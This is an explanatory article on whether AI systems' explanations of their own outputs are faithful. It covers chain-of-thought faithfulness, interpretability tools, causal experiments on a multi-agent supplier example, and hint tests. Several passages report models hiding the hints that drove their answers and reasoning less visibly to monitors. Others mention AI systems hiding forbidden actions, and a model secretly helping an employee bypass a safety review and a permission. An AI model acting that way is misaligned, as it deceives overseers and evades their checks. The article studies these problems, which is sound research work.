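# AI systems that explain their own outputs, alone and in systems of interacting agents

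## What does it mean for an AI system to explain its own output?

A self-explanation is an AI system's own statement, in natural language, of why it produced an output or took an action. For example, a user pastes in a film review and asks whether it is favourable, and the chatbot answers that it is, adding that words like "fantastic" and "memorable" point that way. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) gives this example and uses the term "self-explanation" for the reasons chatbots give with their answers. The term also fits reasons that a user asks for afterwards and reasons that one AI system passes to another.

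People want an AI system to explain its output so that they can decide whether to rely on an answer, find out what went wrong, or contest a decision. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022) complained in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* that almost no AI system could give a satisfying answer to the simple question "Why did you do that?" Language models now answer it immediately and fluently, but their answers may not be true. We need a few distinctions before we can ask whether they are.

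### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It is built with deep learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as using large computational resources to help a model learn complex relationships from its training data. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to improve its predictions, and nobody writes its rules by hand.

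To write an answer, the model takes in the text so far and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The program draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A paragraph takes a hundred or more rounds. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers and different explanations.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) points out that when a user asks a model to explain an output, generating the explanation is another execution of the model. The model receives the original question, its output and the user's "why?", and predicts what follows, token by token. No step in this procedure looks up how the output was produced. Sarkar concludes that the explanation cannot reflect the process behind the output, and coins the word "exoplanation" for text that has the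 form of an explanation without that grounding. This conclusion assumes that the model has no access to information about its earlier computation when it writes the explanation. Experiments can settle whether that assumption holds, but a description of next-token prediction does not.

### Text before, with and after the answer

People use the word "explanation" for text that a model writes before, alongside, or after its answer. Only text that comes before the answer can have helped to produce it.

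A chain of thought is the text a language model writes while working towards its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides measure 5 and 12 centimetres. A typical model first writes that it needs the third side, then applies Pythagoras's theorem (25 + 144 = 169, and the square root of 169 is 13), then adds the three sides, and finally answers 30 centimetres. Each line it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Recent reasoning models use special tags to separate this text from the final answer (*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, 2026).

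A formula in *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on AI in mobile networks, makes the order explicit. Let x be the question, t the chain of thought and y the answer. The probability that the model writes this chain and then this answer is

p(t, y | x) = p(t | x) · p(y | x, t)

The last factor is the probability of the answer given the question and the chain, so a different chain can lead to a different answer.

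When the explanation follows the answer in the same reply, the order is reversed. If e is the explanation, the product becomes p(y | x) · p(e | x, y), so e cannot have contributed to y, which was generated first. The request for an explanation can still change the answer, because it is part of the prompt x. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which asking for explanations made models less accurate. If the model gives its reasons before its answer, they work as a chain of thought, even if they are labelled an explanation.

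When a user asks a model to explain an output it has already completed, the explanation comes in a new turn of the conversation. The user's wording is now also part of the input, and language models tend to agree with the people they are talking to, so a sceptical "why?" and an admiring one can draw different replies. The explanation doesn't have to come from the same model, since the user could paste the exchange into another company's chatbot and get an explanation that reads just as well.

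Of these texts, only the chain of thought can shape the answer, and it may not do so. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes chains that the model's computation uses from chains that serve mainly as rationalisation after the fact. Barez and colleagues use the triangle problem to show how a chain could misrepresent the computation. Someone adds a false line to the prompt, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model may copy the 32 into its last step and answer 32 without mentioning where the figure came from. The chain still looks like a calculation, though the answer came from the added line. Researchers often overlook this problem. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and found that about 21.7% based a central claim on the chain being a true account of the model's computation.

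### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly states what caused the behaviour, and plausible if it sounds right to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged their field to distinguish the two qualities, after finding that many authors conflated them.

An explanation can be convincing or faithful without being both. Suppose a model labels the review "Fantastic cast, fantastic budget, and I left after an hour" as positive, and explains that the word "fantastic" appears twice. Readers will think this a poor reason, since the review is plainly hostile. But if deleting the word flips the label to negative, the explanation was faithful, because the model did rely on that word.

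Barez and colleagues describe an opposite case, in which researchers traced the internal activity of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Part of the activity computed the sum, and part resembled a lookup table, with entries such as "something near 36 plus something near 60". When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model convincingly described adding digit by digit and carrying, as children learn to do at school, but left out the lookup table.

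Readers can judge whether an explanation is plausible by reading it, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that they can't judge its faithfulness to the model's reasoning that way, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that supposedly highlights the words on which a model based its answer. It actually highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users make better decisions with this tool because the odd-looking highlights put them off the wrong answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one can do real harm. In another of their examples, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend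 and takes the attached explanation for the model's actual grounds, and a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge.

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026), a paper on language models' accounts of human choices, cites psychological findings that people, too, may lack direct access to the processes behind their own judgements. They can also give convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes an experimenter has secretly altered.

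Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask whether it is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input. Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness into four conditions. The stated steps must matter to the conclusion; the conclusion must depend on them and not on some unstated motive; the explanation must disclose every critical factor; and the reasoning must be sound by the standards of its subject. Soundness fits poorly with the other conditions and is better treated as a separate virtue. Barez and colleagues grant that a model can reason incorrectly, and an accurate account of bad reasoning is still accurate, as the "fantastic" review shows.

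### What makes an explanation causal

To say that something "drove" a behaviour is to make a causal claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* sets out the interventionist account, under which C causes E if some possible intervention on C, one that affects E only through C, would change E or its probability. A causal explanation therefore implies what would have happened if the factor it names had been different. Most tests of faithfulness depend on constructing a counterfactual, a version of the situation in which one thing changes and the rest stays the same, and checking whether the behaviour changes too.

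The encyclopedia's example of a failed explanation is a man who says he isn't pregnant because he takes birth control pills. Even if he does take them, he would not have become pregnant without them, so they don't explain why he isn't pregnant. A language model's explanation can fail in the same way if it cites a real feature of the input, even one that supports the answer, when the answer would have been the same without it. The definition's mention of probability also matters here, because a model chooses its words partly at random. A factor can therefore be a cause if it makes an answer more frequent, even if it doesn't produce that answer on every run.

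Roy and colleagues define two standards for a system that reports on itself: correlational faithfulness is how far its behaviour is consistent with the report, and causal faithfulness is how far its behaviour would follow the report if someone changed it. An explanation written after an answer may correctly describe what caused that answer, but it cannot meet the causal standard for it. A chain of thought can meet the causal standard, and so can a reason that a system writes down and then reads before its next step.

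### Justifications and self-descriptions

A reply to "why?" may justify an action without explaining what caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour. But a corrupt Chancellor might introduce it because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The obesity argument would then justify the tax but not explain why she introduced it.

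A justification of a model's output gives reasons to think the output is correct. The working in the triangle problem justifies "30 centimetres" regardless of how the model arrived at it. A justification is often all a user needs. Sarkar observes that someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula wants to know what the formula does and whether it is correct, and would gain little from an account of the network that wrote it. The harm comes when the user mistakes the justification for an account of what caused the output and concludes that nothing else played a part.

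A general self-description, such as "I am cautious", may be accurate over thousands of answers without explaining any one of them, because it doesn't identify a feature of the case that could have been different. If a model declines to suggest a dose and adds that it is careful about medicine, it has only categorized the refusal. If it writes that it declined because the patient is a child, it has made a causal claim, which anyone can check by changing the child to an adult and asking again.

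### Programs that could read back their rules

Some earlier programs could answer "why" from a record. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford developed in the 1970s, advised doctors on infectious diseases. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules from human experts, and each rule had a number for the strength of the evidence. Its explanations began as a convenience for programmers. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the project, describes how Edward Shortliffe added a command, RULE, that displayed the rule MYCIN was currently trying as code in the programming language LISP. The team realised that a doctor might benefit from seeing the same rule in English and wrote a translator. Randall Davis then renamed the command WHY and added a companion, HOW.

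*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which MYCIN asks whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism. It lists three facts it has already established about the organism (its stain, shape and relation to oxygen) and prints the rest of Rule 037: if the patient did not acquire the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.8, for the family Enterobacteriaceae. If the doctor types WHY again, the program gives its larger goal of identifying the organism and the rule that connects the organism's category to its identity. The doctor can type HOW to ask how the program established a fact. For the stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor answered.

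MYCIN could do this because it built a "history tree" as it worked. Each node recorded a goal, the questions and rules the program had tried for it, and whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, why it had failed. The WHY and HOW commands printed entries from this tree. The explanation drew on the rules that had produced the behaviour, so it was unlikely to misdescribe that behaviour. Designers of later symbolic agents, which also worked with explicit rules and goals, could use the same method.

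MYCIN could not justify its rules. Clancey ran into this limit when he tried to teach medical students from the rule base (*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*). One rule forbids giving the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under eight, but the program did not contain the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. MYCIN also could not explain why it asked one question before another. Often the reason was just the order in which people had entered the rules. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not do so either.

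When asked why a six-year-old should not take tetracycline, a language model can readily describe the drug's effects on teeth and bones, which is the justification MYCIN lacked. But the model has no history tree listing which named rules succeeded or failed. It computes by operating on large arrays of numbers, and it writes its explanation as a continuation of the conversation rather than retrieving it from a log of reasons.

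### Agents, traces and a supplier

Many language models now take actions as well as answer questions. An agent is a system that chooses actions over several steps. Today it is often a language model with tools, which are functions that fetch information, for example by reading an email, or change something in the world, for example by making a bank transfer. *Sapien* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a control program gives the model the task and the history of tool calls and their results, and the model outputs the next call. This repeats until the model decides that the task is complete. An agent's trace is the recorded sequence of its messages, actions and observations. In a multi-agent system, several agents act, exchange messages and affect one another's results.

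A trace holds less information than MYCIN's history tree, though the two look similar. It can show that an agent read an email and then transferred money, but not that the agent made the transfer because of the email. If the trace includes a statement by the agent that the email was its reason, that statement is a self-explanation and, like any other, may be unfaithful.

In an invented case, a company uses two agents to choose a supplier. A research agent looks into each candidate and sends notes to an analyst agent, which sees only the notes and decides which candidates to keep. The notes on one supplier mention late deliveries and prices, and include the research agent's remark that the firm seems a poor choice. The analyst agent rejects the supplier. When the company's purchasing manager asks why, the analyst agent replies that the reason was late deliveries.

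The trace now contains the notes, the rejection and the reply. The reply is plausible, since late deliveries are a good reason to reject a supplier. It is faithful only if the late deliveries influenced the decision, and the manager cannot tell from the trace whether the analyst agent would have kept the supplier if the notes had shown every delivery arriving on time.

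## How does self-explanation differ from interpretability and causal inference?

The analyst agent's self-explanation of why it rejected the supplier is only more text, and the purchasing manager doesn't have to rely on it. The manager can run an experiment, changing the notes and measuring how often the agent rejects the supplier under different conditions. The manager can also have an engineer use an interpretability tool to examine the numbers the model computes as it reads the notes and produces its answer.

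Asking a model to explain its output takes far less work than the other methods, and anyone can do it because it needs no access to the model's workings. But the reply shows only that the model gives this account in this conversation. *Introspective Interpretability* (Li, 2024) describes a trade-off between faithfulness and scale. Asking works for any model and any question but doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation, while analyzing a model's mechanisms is more faithful but requires painstaking manual work.

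### Changing one thing and running the system again

Causal inference is the study of how to establish what causes what. One of its basic tools is the structural causal model, which consists of a set of variables and, for each variable, a rule that gives its value from its direct causes and an element of chance. In the supplier case, let D be the delivery record in the notes, M the research agent's remark that the firm seems a poor choice, R the analyst agent's decision, and E its later explanation. Leaving out the prices, the rules are

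M = g(D, U₁)

R = f(D, M, U₂)

E = h(D, M, R, U₃)

The U terms stand for chance, including the random draw of tokens. The rule f produces the decision, and h produces the explanation. Both rules take the delivery record as an input, but they may use it differently. The decision might not depend on the record at all, even if the explanation cites it every time.

The manager could go through old traces and count how often the agent rejected suppliers with late deliveries. But the research agent probably makes most of its disparaging remarks about firms that deliver late. Late suppliers would then have more rejections even if the analyst agent responded only to the remarks. An intervention avoids this problem. The notation do(M = absent) means that someone sets M by hand, overriding the rule that normally produces it, and leaves the other rules alone. The causal effect of a factor on a behaviour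 is then

P(behaviour | do(factor present)) − P(behaviour | do(factor absent))

To estimate it, the manager runs the agent many times with the factor and many times without it, and subtracts one rate from the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent rejects the supplier in 80 of 100 runs on the complete notes. When the manager deletes the research agent's remark, it rejects the supplier in 30 of 100. When the manager restores the remark and deletes the delivery record instead, it rejects the supplier in 78 of 100. The effects are

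remark: 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50

delivery record: 0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02

The agent's explanation fails this test. The agent gave the late deliveries as its reason, but deleting them made almost no difference. Deleting the remark, which the agent hadn't mentioned, prevented more than half of the rejections.

With 100 runs of each version, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the delivery record is −9 to +13 percentage points. Narrowing that to 3 points either way would take about 1,400 runs of each version. The effect is also an average, whereas the manager asked about one rejection. If the measured rates are exact, the agent rejects the supplier in 80 of every 100 runs with the remark and 30 of every 100 without it. At most 30 of the 80 rejections would have happened anyway, so the remark made the difference in at least 50. The agent kept the supplier in only 20 runs with the remark, so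 at least 10 of the 30 rejections that would happen anyway must be among the 80, and the remark made the difference in at most 70. The chance that the remark was decisive in the manager's case is therefore between 62.5% and 87.5%, and more runs would not narrow that range.

The result also depends on what the manager changes. The research agent may have written its remark because of the late deliveries. If so, they led to the rejection through the remark, and the analyst agent's answer is partly right about the pair of agents but wrong about what the analyst agent itself responded to. To find out, the manager would have to change the delivery record before the research agent sees it and run both agents. Deleting one factor at a time can also miss a backup cause. If deleting both the remark and the delivery record cut rejections from 30 to 5 (another invented number), the record would matter,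 but mainly when the remark is absent. Deleting the record also differs from replacing it with a spotless one, which would give the agent a reason to keep the supplier.

These experiments took 300 runs to test two factors, and someone first had to suspect that the remark mattered. They also require the same model under the same conditions, which is harder to arrange once an agent's actions have changed something in the world. Finally, rejection rates alone don't show how the remark had its effect, such as whether the model treated it as evidence about the firm or as something close to an instruction.

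### Reading and editing internal activity

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token in the text. An engineer who has the model's files can record and alter the activations, but a customer who uses the model through a company's website usually can't.

Activation patching is an experiment that uses the same effect formula, with some of the model's internal activations as the factor. In the supplier case, the engineer would record the model's activations as it reads the notes with the remark, then run the model on the notes without the remark while copying in some of the recorded activations at a chosen layer and token. If rejections rose from 30 towards 80, the copied activations would carry some of the remark's influence.

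*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar swap, carried out at Anthropic on the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers then suppressed the activity that represented Texas and inserted activity for California, which they had identified from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". It had therefore used an intermediate step, the name of the state, that it never wrote down. But such edits can be unnatural. To make the model give a synonym instead of an antonym, the researchers had to insert the relevant activity at six times its usual strength, and a model in that state may not behave as it normally would.

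Before they could replace "Texas", the researchers had to find it. Single neurons are a poor guide because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation x as a weighted sum of patterns from a very large stock:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here each d is a pattern and each a is its weight. Training pushes nearly all the weights to zero, so a few patterns account for each activation. These patterns, which researchers call features, often match recognisable concepts. A person or a language model names each feature after looking at texts that activate it. Some concepts may have no feature, and the names can be wrong. An active feature shows only that the model represents a concept, not that the concept affected its output. An analyst agent whose output did not depend on the delivery record might still have an active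 feature for lateness because it had read the word "late".

To see how features affect one another, Lindsey and colleagues built a more interpretable replacement for parts of the model, with 30 million features, and traced the connections that led to a given output in an attribution graph. Because the graph describes the replacement, they used it to form hypotheses, which they tested by suppressing features in the real model. They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

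One published case, cited by Barez and colleagues, is the sum 36 + 59, which the model said it solved by carrying digits, as taught in school. The graph showed two parallel routes. One estimated the answer, going from "something near 36 plus something near 60" to "the sum is near 92". The other worked out the last digit from a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. The researchers traced the model's activity again in the longer conversation where they asked for its method, and found the same features active.

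The model's account was partly right, since it did combine the 6 and the 9, but the graph contained a rough estimate of the whole sum instead of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process that nobody had described to it. They have causal evidence for part of the addition mechanism. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active when the model was predicting the year in a journal citation, and replacing it with the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9" changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. Other models may add differently. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an addition module in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that represents numbers as positions on circles.

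The addition example shows that a model can do something well and still describe its method wrongly. It is weaker evidence about explanations like the analyst agent's, which names a factor in the input. A model could be unable to describe how it does arithmetic and still report correctly that a remark had influenced its answer.

### Tools that describe activations in words

Features and graphs take expertise to read, so researchers have trained language models to translate activations into ordinary sentences. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle from a copy of the model it was to examine. They wrote prompts such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" with placeholder tokens in front, and added a recorded activation v to the oracle's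 own activity h at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The formula scales the insertion to the size of the activity already there. The oracles trained on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about the hidden instructions a model had received, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words just before or after the point where the activation was recorded. Training took 10 hours of processor time for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 90 hours on a newer processor for one with 70 billion.

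In one test, the researchers tried the oracles on 20 models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. But a correct answer may not reveal much about the model's internal state. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) points out that an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text, as any reader of the conversation could.

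A natural-language autoencoder doesn't need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two further copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a passage of text, and the reconstructor, which sees only the text, tries to rebuild the activation. If ĥ is the rebuilt version, training reduces the average of

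‖h − ĥ‖²

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* judges a text description of an activation by how accurately the activation can be reconstructed from it, because nobody knows what an activation really encodes and researchers therefore can't grade the text directly. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction, the tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

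This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers kept it readable by first training both parts on summaries of ordinary text and then penalising departures from that style. The verbaliser still produces false claims. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, it might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such claims usually fit the theme of the passage even when the details are false, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

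They also checked whether the text describes activity that affects the output. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The verbaliser's text at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, and the model usually finished the couplet with "rabbit". They then edited the text, changing the rabbit to a mouse, the carrot to cheese and the word "habit" to "house". They converted the edited text back into an activation and used the difference between the two versions to steer the model. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the edit worked only about half the time. This is fair evidence that the text described a real plan, though incompletely.

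Both tools start as copies of the model they describe and produce fluent sentences about why it might be acting as it is, but their output is not a self-explanation. The analyst agent writes its explanation in answer to the manager, with the notes and its own decision in its context. A verbaliser writes from the agent's activations in a separate run, and the agent never receives the result. If the verbaliser's text mentioned distrust of the supplier and the agent cited late deliveries, the agent would not have contradicted itself. The manager would have accounts from two different programs, either of which could be wrong.

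### Testing the tools against experiments

If these tools reveal why a model acted, they should help someone to predict what it would do in a slightly different situation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, put that to the test in August 2026. All four authors had worked on activation oracles and three of them on natural-language autoencoders, so they knew the tools well. To get enough cases with known answers, they built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated system that finds odd behaviour and runs experiments on it in four steps:

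1. It runs a target model on a large set of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes-or-no question for deciding whether a response shows the behaviour, and that question stays fixed from then on.
3. An investigator agent edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how the rate of the behaviour changes. It does this 5 to 15 times for each behaviour.
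4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

Google's model Gemma-3-27B misread a short function, randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by its first number, rounds down and adds its second. randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" without changing the calculation, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30, so the original names raised the error rate by about 83 percentage points. In another case, a model helped an employee get around a safety review in secret because its instructions were to be "direct, honest, and bold".

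Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured results, not the investigator's written explanations. The explanations are often convincing, but many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. From each investigation they took up to four claims that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and as false if it had changed it by at most 15. The false claims are hard to spot because the investigator had selected each of them as worth testing. These investigations cost about $1.90 each, excluding the cost of running the target model.

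A second model, the predictor, then read the original transcript and one claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The others had only the transcript and served as a baseline. The scores below cover 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

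| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Varying the number of tool calls did not change it, and neither did leaving Claude Fable 5 running overnight to look for better ways to use the tools.

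The predictors did respond to the tools' output. In one case where this helped, Gemma had recommended the program MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if the user added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The autoencoder's text contained no sign that Gemma represented the difference between programs that can and can't generate text. The predictor lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25, which was correct because the added requirement didn't change Gemma's recommendation.

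In another case, the autoencoder's text misled the predictor. A user asked Gemma about the goals that people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel named "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function. The autoencoder's text was about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that the default didn't matter. A predictor with only the transcript had noticed that the name appeared nowhere except in that default.

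Karvonen and colleagues attribute the result to a lack of causal information in the tools' output. The output nearly always described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but the transcript already showed both, and the prediction depended on whether one caused the other. The natural-language autoencoder's text stated such a connection for only three of the 479 true claims checked. Vaguer hints were common, but adding them to the transcript-only predictions improved the score by just 0.001. The tools also tended to make predictors more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the changes roughly cancelled out.

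This also helps explain why the same kinds of tools had done well on models with secrets. A secret word that researchers have trained into a model stands out in its activations because it appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually in the prompt, along with everything else that might have caused it.

Some researchers value these tools more for suggesting causes than for confirming them, but for some behaviours it is easier to come up with the right cause than to tell that it is right. A natural-language autoencoder helped Anthropic find out that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian because some of its training data paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues described this behaviour and three others to two older Claude models and asked for the five most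 likely causes. For every behaviour, the cause that the tool had helped to find was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts.

Interpretability tools may be more useful than the study's results suggest. Karvonen and colleagues let the predictors read activations but not alter them, because an intervention such as activation patching would come close to running the experiment, so their result doesn't apply to patching. They can't tell whether the activations lack the causal connection or the tools fail to reveal it. They also don't know the highest possible score, because the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without trying them. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories, and more elaborate behaviour may leave clearer traces inside a model. Most importantly, the study covers claims that anyone who can run the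 target model can test directly, and developers need interpretability tools most when they can't run such tests.

In their summary, Karvonen and colleagues apply the result to the reports that Anthropic publishes with its new models. Such a report might state that a model thought its bypass of a permission was legitimate. This claim about a belief reassures readers only if it implies that the model would not have gone ahead had it thought the bypass was illegitimate. Karvonen and colleagues think that causal claims based on these tools should count only as "suggestive evidence" until the tools improve. They also note that most such reports don't compare the tool's output with what a careful reader could learn from the transcript. A reader can learn a lot from it, as the baseline score of about 0.81 shows. The same baseline is a fair standard for self-explanations, because a model explaining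 itself can read the same transcript.

### Where developers want to use the tools

Developers have become more interested in questions of this kind. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

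One of Lindsey's reasons is that models may be putting less of their reasoning into words. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take, and developers have to find out why. According to Lindsey, these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which factors in its situation drove its decisions.

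A tool that reads activations may help investigators learn what a model was thinking, and often no other evidence exists. In the CHIVE study, such tools added nothing on questions such as which factors drove a decision. Investigators can answer that question more reliably by changing the factors and running the model again, provided they can recreate the situation without a real target.

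## How accurate are models' accounts of why they answered as they did?

The purchasing manager needed 300 runs to check one explanation from the analyst agent. To measure how often models explain themselves accurately, researchers need tests they can repeat on thousands of answers. They mostly use two. In a hint test, they plant a cause in the prompt and check whether the explanation mentions it. In a simulatability test, they give the explanation to an observer and measure how much it helps the observer predict the model's behaviour in similar cases.

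Models have acknowledged a planted hint in about a quarter to nine-tenths of the cases where it changed their answer, depending on the model, the hint and the scoring method. In simulatability tests, which measure how well an observer can predict a model's answers, explanations usually help, but most of the observer's errors remain.

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they added cues to prompts, such as an expert's supposed opinion or worked examples whose answers followed a pattern of position. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned them. Young's own version has four steps:

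1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Pick a wrong option, say D, and ask again with a hint that favours it, such as a sentence stating that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to D.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The model's score is the share of the kept cases in which it acknowledged the hint.

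*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested whether models trained to write long chains of thought acknowledge hints in the prompt that change their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged these hints 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

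Young ran the test on 12 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, with 498 exam questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model's chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. Young also scored the same chains by searching for keywords and passing the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

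| What the hint cited | Cases | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

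The professor hint has either the second-lowest rate or the highest, depending on the scoring method. One method is a keyword search that counts any mention of the professor. In the other method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain of thought relied on the professor's opinion for its answer. A chain can mention the opinion and then argue for D as if on independent grounds, so a reader can see that the hint was present but not that it affected the answer.

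Percentages from different hint tests are hard to compare. Young reports an acknowledgement rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Chen and colleagues' figure for the same model. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader standard of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model account for the gap. Whether a hint favours a right or wrong answer may also matter. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. All of Young's own hints favoured wrong answers.

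These figures describe the chain of thought, which many users never open. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of chains but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93.0% and 0.0%. The prompt asked models to choose an option but didn't ask what influenced them, so Young's conclusion that they systematically suppress the acknowledgement goes further than the evidence. Whatever the reason, a user who reads only the final answer usually sees no mention of the hint.

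### Newer models and less obvious cues

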